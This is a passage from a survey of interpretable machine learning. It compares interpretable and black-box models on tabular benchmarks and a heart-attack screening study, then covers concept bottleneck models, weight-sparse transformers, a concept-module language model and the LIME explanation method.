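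Billa and colleagues, in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested interpretable models only against each other, so their results can't measure the accuracy gap with opaque models. The results do show how much accuracy depends on which interpretable model a developer tries. The team ran nine methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets, with four methods used in both groups. In regression, explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best. Simple properties of a dataset, such as how linear it is, helped predict which method would win. In classification, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next, and the same properties didn't help predict it.

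A bank that wants to predict default therefore has to try several interpretable models. That takes computing time, because the methods that search for the sparsest model took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues call this an "interpretability tax".

### Pretrained models and the TabArena leaderboard

Most of these comparisons predate tabular foundation models, which now predict best on tables. Developers train such a model, a neural network, once on a huge number of tables, so that others can apply it to new tables without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. A program invents tables by drawing a random network of causes and effects, passing numbers through it, and choosing some of the resulting quantities as columns and one as the outcome. Developers then train the neural network to predict hidden outcomes in these tables. A bank,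 for example, would enter its past loans with their outcomes, along with a new applicant, and get a prediction straight away. The bank never fits its own model, so it has no curves, points or tree to inspect.

TabArena, a leaderboard that its maintainers keep up to date, compares such models with older ones on 51 datasets. Its main score is an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Each dataset serves as a match between two models, and the one with the lower error wins. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected win rate is

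1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so TabArena assigns 1000 points to a random forest with default settings.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied the leaderboard on June 10, 2026. In the table below, TabPFN-3 is a pretrained model with default settings, RealMLP is a neural network trained from scratch, and LightGBM uses boosted trees. For every model here except TabPFN-3, the leaderboard's makers searched for good settings (tuning) and then combined several versions (ensembling).

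| Model | Elo, June 2026 | Expected win rate against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1673 | 91% |
| RealMLP | 1513 | 80% |
| LightGBM | 1433 | 72% |
| EBM | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | 1171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 14% |

The EBM clearly beats the simplest interpretable models and probably beats a tuned random forest, but it loses to LightGBM on roughly seven datasets in ten.

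The leaderboard's top models have since moved further ahead of the EBM. When Cheng and colleagues reproduced the leaderboard at the end of October, it had 99 entries. Two pretrained models led it, Kumo-Tabular with an Elo rating of 1957 and LimiX-2 with 1948. TabPFN-3 had dropped to twelfth place with 1626, and LightGBM had 1411, which gives Kumo-Tabular an expected win rate of 96% against LightGBM. Elo ratings depend on which models are competing, so subtracting the EBM's June rating from an October one would be misleading. But Kumo-Tabular is 331 points above TabPFN-3, which was 401 points above the EBM in June, so Kumo-Tabular would probably beat an EBM well over 95% of the time.

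Elo measures how often a model wins, and a model can win often by tiny margins. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.001 AUROC on nine datasets and loses by 0.050 on a tenth. A's 90% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points, although B's average AUROC is 0.004 higher.

TabArena therefore also publishes improvability. evaluma's *Distance from the Best* defines this as the average percentage by which a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. The two measures can rank models differently. In October, LimiX-2 had a slightly lower Elo than Kumo-Tabular but also a lower improvability (3.3% against 4.4%), so it won a little less often but was closer to the best result on average. LightGBM's improvability was 17.1%. If error means 1 − AUROC, a model that scores 0.850 on a dataset and would have to cut its error by 17.1% to match the best model is 0.026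 behind it. Improvability overstates the gap to any single rival, because the best model differs between datasets.

In a smaller test, the Elo gap between two models suggested a much larger difference in performance than their AUROC scores did. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) ran 13 models on 19 datasets and rated LimiX-2 976 Elo points above XGBoost, which implies that LimiX-2 wins more than 99% of the time. The classification datasets were sorted into six groups by size and column type, and LimiX-2's average AUROC lead within each group ranged from 0.016 to 0.051. A bank would care about a difference of that size, though it somewhat overstates LimiX-2's advantage because XGBoost ran with default settings. Codesota lists no measure of accuracy besides Elo for the EBM, so a bank can't use the June snapshot to determine how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the EBM.

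### A screening study of heart attacks

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) examined one large dataset in far more detail: a 2022 national US telephone survey with 442,067 respondents, of whom 25,108 (5.7%) reported ever having been diagnosed with a heart attack. The task was to identify these people from their other answers. The team trained ten models: two versions of logistic regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees, an EBM, a neural network, and the pretrained models TabPFN v2 and TabICL.

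Published models based on this survey usually report an AUROC near 0.89. With all 39 features, all ten models reached that level. But two features largely revealed the outcome. One recorded whether the respondent had been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and the other whether she had had a chest CT scan. Bin Tareaf and colleagues class both as traces of a diagnosis already made. Using such features is called target leakage, and a model that relies on them is useless for finding people with undiagnosed heart disease.

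The table shows the AUROC of five of the models on all the features, on all but the two leaking ones, and on 15 items that people can report without having seen a doctor.

| Model | All 39 features | Without the two leaking features | 15 self-reported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
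| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |

Removing the two features lowered every model's score by about 0.05 and left all ten within 0.0045 of one another. The EBM was 0.0010 behind the best model and was nominally first on the 15 self-reported items. The choice of features thus mattered about fifty times as much as the choice between the EBM and the strongest black box. TabPFN v2 came last partly because it was given only samples of 10,000 rows, while TabICL was given all 265,240 training rows.

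Before running the comparison, the team decided to count the EBM as no worse than a rival if it trailed by less than 0.005. It met this standard against all nine rivals. The test is weak because the margin is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the ten models, and logistic regression might well have passed too. Logistic regression's result is more informative, since it came within 0.0035 of the best model. When a weighted sum does that well, the data contain few interactions or sharp bends for a flexible model to exploit.

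Computing time differed much more than accuracy. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

#### Editing the model to close a sex gap

Screening with a score requires a threshold above which people are called in for tests. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose one that should detect at least 85% of past heart attacks. At that threshold, the EBM detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five random splits of the data and was almost the same for XGBoost, so opacity does not explain it.

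Because an EBM is a sum of separate terms, the team could edit it directly. They set the term for sex and every pair term involving sex to zero, which reduced the gap to 4.3 points. They attribute the remainder to other features that act as proxies for sex, and write that such proxies account for most of the disparity. That seems to conflict with their own figures, since removing the sex terms eliminated two thirds of the gap. They then added a separate constant to the scores of each sex, which reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

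Adding a constant to every woman's score has the same effect as lowering the threshold for women, which a hospital can also do with a black box. Separate thresholds reduced XGBoost's gap to 1.1 points, about as well as the edit did for the EBM. Editing has the advantage of leaving a record of exactly which terms changed, so an auditor can read the changes and reverse them.

All of these repairs made other measures worse. The share of healthy people whom the EBM correctly left alone fell from 67.9% to 66.4%. Among people called in for tests, the share who really had had a heart attack also differed more between the sexes, by 7.0 percentage points instead of 3.8. When a condition is more common in one group, equalising detection rates generally widens the difference between groups in how likely a positive result is to be correct.

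#### Uncertainty, explanations and the following year

The team also converted each score into a set of possible answers ("heart attack", "no heart attack" or both) that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The sets met this target on average, but they contained the correct answer for only 86% of men and 82% of people over 60. The pattern was the same for the EBM, XGBoost and TabICL. Calibrating each group separately fixed the problem, but the share of older people who received both answers, and so needed a doctor's judgement, rose from 59% to 71%.

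An EBM's terms show which features most affect its predictions, so the team could check post-hoc explanation methods against a known answer. When they applied LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, to the EBM, only about six of LIME's top ten features were in the true top ten, no matter how much computing time they allowed.

Finally, they applied all the models, with their 2022 thresholds, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. Every model lost between 0.0009 and 0.0016 AUROC. The EBM's loss was at the upper end of that range, though differences this small mean little.

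The study's results may not carry over to other tasks. The survey can record a heart attack only if the person survived it and knows that it happened, and some leakage probably remains, for example in how recently a person had a check-up. The columns are mostly coarse questionnaire answers. A black box might gain more from a hospital's laboratory results and years of measurements.

### Additive models on unfamiliar data

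The 2023 respondents closely resembled those of 2022, so that test gives little evidence about harsher changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether an additive model handles inputs unlike any in its training data better than boosted trees do. The paper's model, CoGA²M, learns smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features. On a standard collection of 300 datasets, it ranked in the top third of about 30 models.

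The test of distribution shift used 40 regression datasets, each with a connected region cut out of its interior. Models were trained on the remaining data and tested on the missing part. A search algorithm moved the region to find places where models did badly. A bank would face this kind of shift if its records contained no applicants with middling incomes and middling debts, and it then started receiving them. Both CoGA²M and LightGBM lost accuracy, but CoGA²M lost less, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

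The smoothness of the curves is a plausible explanation. A tree predicts in flat steps, so inside the hole it repeats the value from one of the edges, while a smooth curve continues the trend across it. If that is right, the advantage may not carry over to EBMs, which build their curves from small trees. CoGA²M is also harder to read than an EBM because it starts with a term for every pair of columns. With 50 columns, that is 1,225 surfaces, although a penalty during training shrinks many of them.

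The experiment covers only one black-box model and one kind of shift, in which the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome doesn't. It doesn't cover cases where a misleading pattern in the training data later disappears, as would happen if a hospital changed how it treated asthmatic patients with pneumonia, and smooth curves offer no obvious protection in those cases.

### Why the results differ

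The choice of datasets can change the ranking even among black boxes. *Beyond IID* (Purucker et al., 2026) considered 1,128 datasets for a new benchmark, BeyondArena, and kept 142, including many for which a random split into training and test data would be unrealistic. A bank that investigates past fraud can test on a random sample of old transactions, but one that wants to stop fraud as it happens has to test on transactions later than those it trained on. Other tasks require predictions for a hospital or country that is absent from the training data. In June, pretrained models led or were competitive on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, while boosted trees and conventional neural networks led on larger datasets and on those that required predictions for unseen groups, such as new hospitals or countries.

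Newer pretrained models now also lead that leaderboard, though not in every part of it. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a variant of LightGBM still beats Kumo-Tabular on large datasets and on unseen groups. After tuning and ensembling, Kumo-Tabular's error on the median dataset in the same paper was 6.0% lower than a tuned neural network's, and the LightGBM variant's was 1.3% lower.

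Tuning can matter as much as the type of model. In the tables of *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), LightGBM scores 1178 on TabArena with default settings and 1362 after tuning. That 184-point gain is larger than the 161-point gap between LightGBM and the EBM in June. A researcher who tuned the EBM carefully but left LightGBM at its defaults could easily report that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy. Kruschel and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning every model.

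The EBM's score of 1272 points comes from an ensemble of several EBMs. When the outcome is a quantity, the average of several additive models is still additive, so a person can read it as before. Averaging the models' probabilities for a categorical outcome breaks this additivity, because each model sums its terms before converting the total to a probability. The single EBM that a bank would show to a regulator probably scores a little lower than the ensemble.

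Averages can also hide the cases that matter most to a particular user. In Koike's comparison, pair terms halved the error on bicycle rentals but made almost no difference on diabetes, so an average would describe neither dataset. The finding that 70% of datasets show no loss is good news for a consultant with many clients, but a hospital with a single task needs to know whether its own dataset is among the other 30%.

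Finally, some benchmarks omit the strongest interpretable models, so they fall short of the fair comparison Rudin asks for. Linear and logistic regression are the only interpretable models among the 11 that Purucker and colleagues tested, so their low scores reflect the accuracy lost by requiring a linear model, not by requiring an interpretable one. TabArena includes the EBM but not the optimal trees or symbolic formulas that Billa and colleagues tested. No interpretable method wins consistently in classification, so choosing the best of several could give noticeably better results than using the EBM alone.

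### When to expect a gap

An accuracy gap is likely when the outcome depends on combinations of three or more features, which an additive model with pair terms cannot represent. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies these high-order interactions as the main situation in which additive models lose accuracy in exchange for readability. A gap is also more likely when the data has many columns and enough rows to learn from them, as Doohan and colleagues found for neural networks, and when the outcome contains little randomness, so that small differences between cases are real rather than noise.

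Pretraining has weakened the rule that small datasets favour simple models. A pretrained model has already learned from millions of synthetic tables, so it doesn't have to learn everything from a few hundred rows. On the 36 smallest datasets in TabArena, TabPFN-3 was 253 Elo points ahead of LightGBM in June, slightly more than its lead on the full set. A hospital with data on a thousand patients can no longer assume that its sample is too small for a black box to improve accuracy.

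The gap should be small when the columns are few and already meaningful and the outcome is noisy. The heart-attack survey and many credit and criminal-justice datasets fit this description. A developer can check with little effort by training logistic regression, an EBM with and without pairwise interactions, tuned boosted trees and a pretrained model on the same split. If the EBM improves greatly with pairwise interactions, then interactions matter, and higher-order ones may matter too. If logistic regression is close to the best model, further gains are more likely to come from better columns than from a more complex model. Before trusting these scores, she should look for columns that record the outcome after the fact. In the heart-attack survey, two such columns had a larger effect on the scores than any difference between the models.

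## Interpretable components in image and language models

Points tables, trees and additive models all start from columns that already mean something. A photograph supplies only pixels, and a four-pixel example shows why adding up pixel scores fails. With 1 for white and 0 for black, the pictures 1010 and 0101 are striped, while 1100 and 0011 are blocky. Each position is white in exactly one picture of each class, so, as with the product x₁·x₂ earlier, no sum of separate pixel scores can tell the classes apart. Comparing neighbouring pixels can, because they differ three times in a striped picture and once in a blocky one.

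Text has the same problem. "The food was good, not bad" and "The food was bad, not good" contain the same words, so any model that simply adds up word scores rates them equally. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that reordering the columns of a table loses no information, whereas much of the meaning of images and text depends on the order of their pixels and words. Decision trees have this problem too, since each split tests a single feature.

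Adding terms for neighbouring pixels would solve the four-pixel puzzle, but recognising a bird requires patterns built from smaller patterns, which may appear anywhere in the picture. Large neural networks learn such patterns, so any readable component has to be inside the network. Ordinary training does not reliably produce readable components. A network may spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several unrelated concepts, which researchers call superposition. Some designers therefore constrain part of the network to be readable during training, instead of trying to interpret an ordinary network afterwards.

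### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. A neural network converts the input into scores for named concepts, and a second, usually much simpler, function converts those scores into the answer:

photograph → concept scores → answer.

A hypothetical bird identifier scores two concepts, hooked beak and webbed feet, from 0 to 1. Its second stage calculates 3 × (hooked beak) − 2 × (webbed feet) and classifies the bird as a hawk if the result is positive and a gull otherwise. For a hawk standing in shallow water, the network outputs 0.5 for the beak and 0.8 for the feet. The total is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so the hawk is classified as a gull. A birdwatcher can see that the score for webbed feet is wrong. If she changes it to 0, the total becomes 1.5 and the classification changes to hawk.

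*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones, one group at a time. Its models, which are penalized for surplus information in the concept scores, became more accurate with every group corrected. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), however, one of the comparison models stopped improving after several corrections and then got slightly worse.

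To train both stages together, a developer needs examples that carry concept labels as well as answers. The training procedure minimises

error on the answers + λ × error on the concepts.

At λ = 0, nothing ties the scores to their names, and the model is an ordinary network with one narrow layer. Raising λ makes the scores follow the labels more closely but leaves the network less freedom to reduce its errors on the answers. People used to have to supply the labels. According to *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025), models trained on both images and text can now do this, which removes most of the expense but makes each concept's meaning depend on another black box.

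According to the same paper, the design's main drawback is that the list of concepts limits accuracy. If two species of gull match on every listed concept, no second stage can tell them apart. A longer list raises the limit but gives the user more to read.

### Leakage and side channels

In practice, a bottleneck model can exceed that limit because a concept score can carry more information than a yes or a no. Suppose both species of gull have webbed feet, but the network outputs 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. The second stage can then use this difference to separate the species, and the model's explanation, webbed feet, has nothing to do with how it told them apart. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines such leakage as information about the answer that passes through the concept layer but is not contained in the concept labels. Leakage also undermines corrections,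 because a user who replaces 0.91 with the correct value of 1 erases the hidden signal and may make the answer worse.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* shows leakage in the scores for a concept called "athletic performance". Early in training, these scores clustered by the class the model was about to predict, so they partly encoded the answer itself. A training method that penalises leakage halved the error of the concept scores and cut the paper's measure of leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, so most of the measured leakage remained. According to the paper, a second stage that is too simple can also cause leakage, because the network compensates by encoding extra information in the concept scores. Simplifying the visible part of the model may therefore make it a less faithful explanation.

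*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a test for leakage. The developer shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a frog may carry the concept labels of a truck, and retrains the model with the correct class labels. If predictions depend on the meaning of the concepts, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% on a standard set of images with ten classes. Higher accuracy indicates leakage, which the test did not find in the paper's own model.

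Some designers instead add an explicit side channel, which passes additional information from the input to the second stage without going through the concepts. The concept list then no longer limits accuracy, but the explanation is less complete. Suppose a side channel contributes −2 to the bird identifier's total. The hawk in the water now scores −2.1, and correcting its feet raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer is still "gull". The listed concept contributions remain arithmetically correct, but they omit the side channel, which is the largest reason for the answer.

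In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a language model loses without such a channel. They trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without an unrestricted channel and tested both versions on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations. Accuracy levelled off at about 36% with the channel and 31% without it. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the channel eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The version without the channel could still use about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, so a bottleneck restricted to named concepts would probably have lowered accuracy further.

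### A concept bottleneck for music

Readable concepts may also make a model more robust, a benefit that ordinary accuracy tests miss. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) studied networks that rate film music on eight emotional scales, such as sadness and tension. Their interpretable network first predicts seven qualities that musicians had rated by ear, including dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then combines them in a weighted sum. Training gave equal weight to the emotion error and the concept error. One of the black-box networks had the same layout but was trained without the concept error (λ = 0).

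The team then attacked all the networks with tiny changes to the input, calculated step by step to push each prediction as far from the correct rating as possible. The interpretable network withstood the attack substantially better than the black boxes. It did about as well as black boxes trained on attacked recordings, which takes more computing.

The comparison rules out the layout as the cause of the robustness but does not isolate the effect of the concepts. The interpretable network was also trained on about 5,000 excerpts rated by musicians, while the black boxes were trained only on excerpts from the 360 with emotion ratings. The extra music may account for some of the robustness.

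### Prototype networks

A prototype network learns representations of typical examples of each class, or of parts of them, and scores a new input by its similarity to these prototypes. Its explanation for classifying a bird as a hawk might be that the beak resembles one in a particular training photograph. The method takes less work to set up than a concept bottleneck model because nobody has to label concepts. However, the user learns only that the network treats two patches as similar, and has to guess whether the shape, the colour or the blur made them so.

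The set of prototypes limits accuracy, as a list of concepts does, because the answer can depend only on similarities to stored examples. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a language model of this kind that ties each prototype to a group of similar training texts. PRISM finds the training data related to an output roughly 500 times faster than methods that estimate each text's influence, but it is substantially smaller than Madsen and colleagues' own model.

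### Weight-sparse transformers

Bottlenecks and prototypes make the last steps of a network readable but leave everything before them opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the earlier steps readable too. They worked with transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer's weights set the strength of the connections between its units. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, so each unit affects thousands of others. The researchers forced most weights to be exactly zero, leaving each unit with only a few connections to trace.

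Training starts with a dense network. After every update, all but the largest weights in each part of the network are set to zero. The share of weights kept shrinks over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The networks learn to predict the next token, a word or fragment of text, in Python programs.

The team then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can still do the task. The algorithm learns an on/off switch for every unit and fixes each switched-off unit at its average value, so that it no longer responds to the input. The circuit must reach an error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability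 of about 86%.

#### Two circuits

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the input, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another takes a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. Later, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the quoted text. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model outputs.

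Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested lists. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. If this account is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for simple ones. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete, unpruned model and found that it made the mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for their account of the mechanism, because a plausible but wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict a new failure, especially one shared by other models.

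#### The frontier and its cost

Gao and colleagues measured capability by pretraining loss, which is the model's error in predicting Python code, and interpretability by the average number of connections in the 20 circuits. Lower values are better on both measures. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, because the training procedure has more places to put the same number of connections.

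This frontier leaves out the amount of computing required, which is the method's greatest weakness. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to use. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100, a common chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. A sparse model's weights are scattered among zeros, so they cannot make good use of the faster circuits. Better software would help, but the team believes this kind of sparsity cannot match dense networks in hardware efficiency.

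The team has also not managed to scale past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits simple. Training for longer improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Small circuits for 20 tasks also explain only part of a network. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examined individual weights over the full range of training text. A language model wrote a short account of when each weight matters, and the researchers checked the account on held-out text. They could explain 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5–9% in two dense ones. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remained unexplained.

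#### Localised architectures

Seet and colleagues propose changing the hardware. Graphics processors exchange data quickly and with little overhead, which favours densely connected networks. Hardware with slower links would favour localised architectures, in which each unit does a more complicated job and depends less on the others. A person could then more easily tell which part of the network performs which function. They cite a software precedent from Liu and colleagues, who penalised connections between distant neurons. The resulting networks were more modular and performed only slightly worse, but they were tested only on small tasks.

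Seet and colleagues base their case on an analogy with trees and additive models, which are localised and readable. They expect such hardware to compete only on smaller datasets. Their other precedent is the brain, which is far more localised than a graphics cluster, but they concede that nobody would call it interpretable in the usual sense.

### An additive concept module for language

Madsen and colleagues left the transformer dense and restructured only its final step. They work at Guide Labs, which offers their model, Steerling-8B, through a product called Clarity. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the paper's main conclusion, that a model can be made interpretable with little loss of capability.

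For each token it predicts, a transformer produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which the output layer converts into a score for every possible token. The concept module splits this vector into three parts:

vector = named concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder.

The module estimates how strongly each of 33,732 named concepts is present, multiplies each estimate by a vector learned for that concept, and adds up the results. It does the same for another 101,196 concepts that it learns without labels. The remainder is whatever the two sums do not reproduce. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, every token's score splits exactly into contributions from the named concepts, the unlabelled concepts, and the remainder. In its later training stages, Steerling-8B uses at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts per prediction so that a person can look through them.

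An automated process produced the named concepts. A language model attached about 500 million descriptive tags to passages of text, and the team merged these into the concept library. A smaller model then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. To check the names, the team asked people to rate how well they and alternative names fitted lists of characteristic words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and deliberately chosen near misses 2.72.

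Adding the remainder to the other two parts gives back the original vector exactly, so the module can represent any model that an ordinary transformer can, and the restriction creates no formal accuracy gap. Any loss must come from the training procedure, which adds further objectives, sometimes removes the remainder at random, and uses some of the compute on the concepts. Removing the remainder permanently turns the module into a real bottleneck, which lowered the HellaSwag score from 36% to 31%.

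#### The scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues wanted to know whether the loss grows as models get larger. They trained two types of language model, each with and without the concept module. One type predicts text from left to right. The other, a diffusion model, fills in hidden tokens in blocks and is the type used for Steerling-8B. For each combination, the team trained several model sizes at four computing budgets, found the lowest loss at each budget and fitted a power law,

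loss = a × (computing)^α.

A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as computing increases. For left-to-right models, α was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, α was −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. The table converts these exponents into the fall in loss for each tenfold increase in computing.

| Type of model | Without concept module | With concept module |
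|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

The penalty did not grow within the tested range, and if anything it shrank. Madsen and colleagues describe the effect as a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents for each type of model. They do not conclude that concept models will overtake ordinary ones. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the smallest concept models look worse than they otherwise would, which exaggerates the improvement with scale.

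The computing budgets in this experiment also run only from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper refers to three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁰, a factor of ten. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest budget in the experiment, and has no counterpart without the module.

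The team extrapolated from the small concept models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability than predicted. This fairly close match shows that developers can forecast the performance of such models, but it does not show how much the concept module worsens performance at that size. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty does not grow steeply among small models, but weak evidence about large ones.

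#### How much the concepts explain

Four measures of interpretability improved as computing increased in the same experiment. Concept contribution, the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the remainder, matters most for explanations. It averaged 88% in Steerling-8B before instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests.

That figure includes the unlabelled concepts. If a token's score consists of 2 points from concepts named in advance, 5 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder, the concept contribution is 7/8, or 88%, although the named concepts supply only a quarter of the score. A high concept contribution therefore does not mean that a person can read most of the explanation. Instruction training raised the measured overlap between named and unlabelled concepts from 1.5 to 2.9, so the two groups increasingly carried the same information.

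If the concepts drive the output, strengthening one should change the text. The team tested this by adding a concept's vector inside the network and having a language model grade the results from 0 to 2. Steered text averaged 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt instead, which the team tried on an earlier version of the model, gave scores of 0.91 and 1.59. Steering thus expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced lower-quality text.

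### Mechanisms and concepts

The two projects use "interpretable" in different senses. Gao and colleagues want to know how a network computes its output, while Madsen and colleagues want to know which concepts contributed to it and by how much. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

In the earlier example of the closing quotation mark, the sparse circuit shows where the network detects the opening mark and how it carries the mark's type to the end of the text. A concept module might show that "Python syntax" added three points to the score of the double mark. That would describe the final sum exactly, but it would not show how the network identified the opening mark as double, because the dense transformer that estimates the concepts is as opaque as any other.

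The concept module is broader, giving some account of every token the model produces on any subject, whereas Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's work for each circuit they examined by hand. The concepts would be more useful to an editor who wants to know which topics influenced a paragraph, but a developer who wants to predict a failure nobody has seen yet needs something like the bracket circuit.

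This difference also explains why the projects report such different losses in performance. Sparsity constrains every step of the computation, and capability falls as the constraint tightens. The concept module constrains only the last step, and the network can bypass that constraint. The module's small performance loss is therefore no evidence that developers could expose a network's mechanisms with an equally small loss.

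### Distance from the strongest models

Neither approach has produced a model close to the strongest of late 2026. Even among small models, Steerling-8B is more than two years behind. It averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, compared with 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, both small open models from 2024. The gap with Llama 3 8B widens after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six benchmarks and Llama 3 8B averages 55.4%.

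It is unclear how much of this gap is due to interpretability. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much computing as theirs. They also found that their training had hidden too much of the text for part of the run and included too little mathematics and code. None of these handicaps is inherent in the concept module, which they expect to make up less than 1% of the parameters at the size of the strongest models. No one has tested whether a model of that size would keep its explanations readable.

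The sparse transformers are much further behind. They handle at most a few hundred tokens of Python at a time, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that they are much smaller than frontier models and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained. Gao and colleagues hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. A larger budget could narrow Steerling's gap, but sparse networks would still be inefficient, and Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. The team has also begun to study dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between the two. In early experiments, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark.

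## Explaining a black-box model after training

Networks redesigned to be interpretable still perform worse than the best ordinary ones, so a developer who wants the best performance usually trains a black box and explains it afterwards. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but the explanations only approximate how the model reached them, which is why Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions.

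Most of the methods never look inside the model. They change its inputs, record how the output moves and summarise the result. Suppose a bank's model uses two facts about a borrower and predicts these risks of default:

| Late payment | High debt | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 8% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% |

Half of all borrowers have a late payment and half have high debt, independently of each other, so the average prediction is 13%. The bank approves anyone whose prediction is below 11%. It refuses an applicant with both problems, and she asks why. The table fully explains the refusal because the model uses only two facts about her. If it used 300, nobody could write the table down, and the bank would have to work from a sample of its entries.

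### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave almost like a weighted sum near a particular case.

LIME first splits the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message, patches of a photograph or facts on a form. It then creates many variations by removing parts at random, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to variations that resemble the original. Finally, it fits a linear model that minimises

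sum of (closeness to the original) × (black-box output − linear output)²

while using no more than a set number of parts.

For the refused applicant, let the original case have a weight of 1, a variation with one fact changed 1/4, and the variation with both changed 1/16. The best fit, in percentage points, is

risk = −6.2 + 18.8 × (late payment) + 16.8 × (high debt).

This gives her a risk of 29.4%, close to the model's 30%. For a borrower with neither problem it gives −6.2%, which is impossible, but a LIME explanation is only meant to be accurate near the case it explains. Whoever runs LIME chooses how near. If they gave all four rows of the table equal weight, the two slopes would drop to 14 and 12, so the explanation depends partly on a setting that the applicant never sees.

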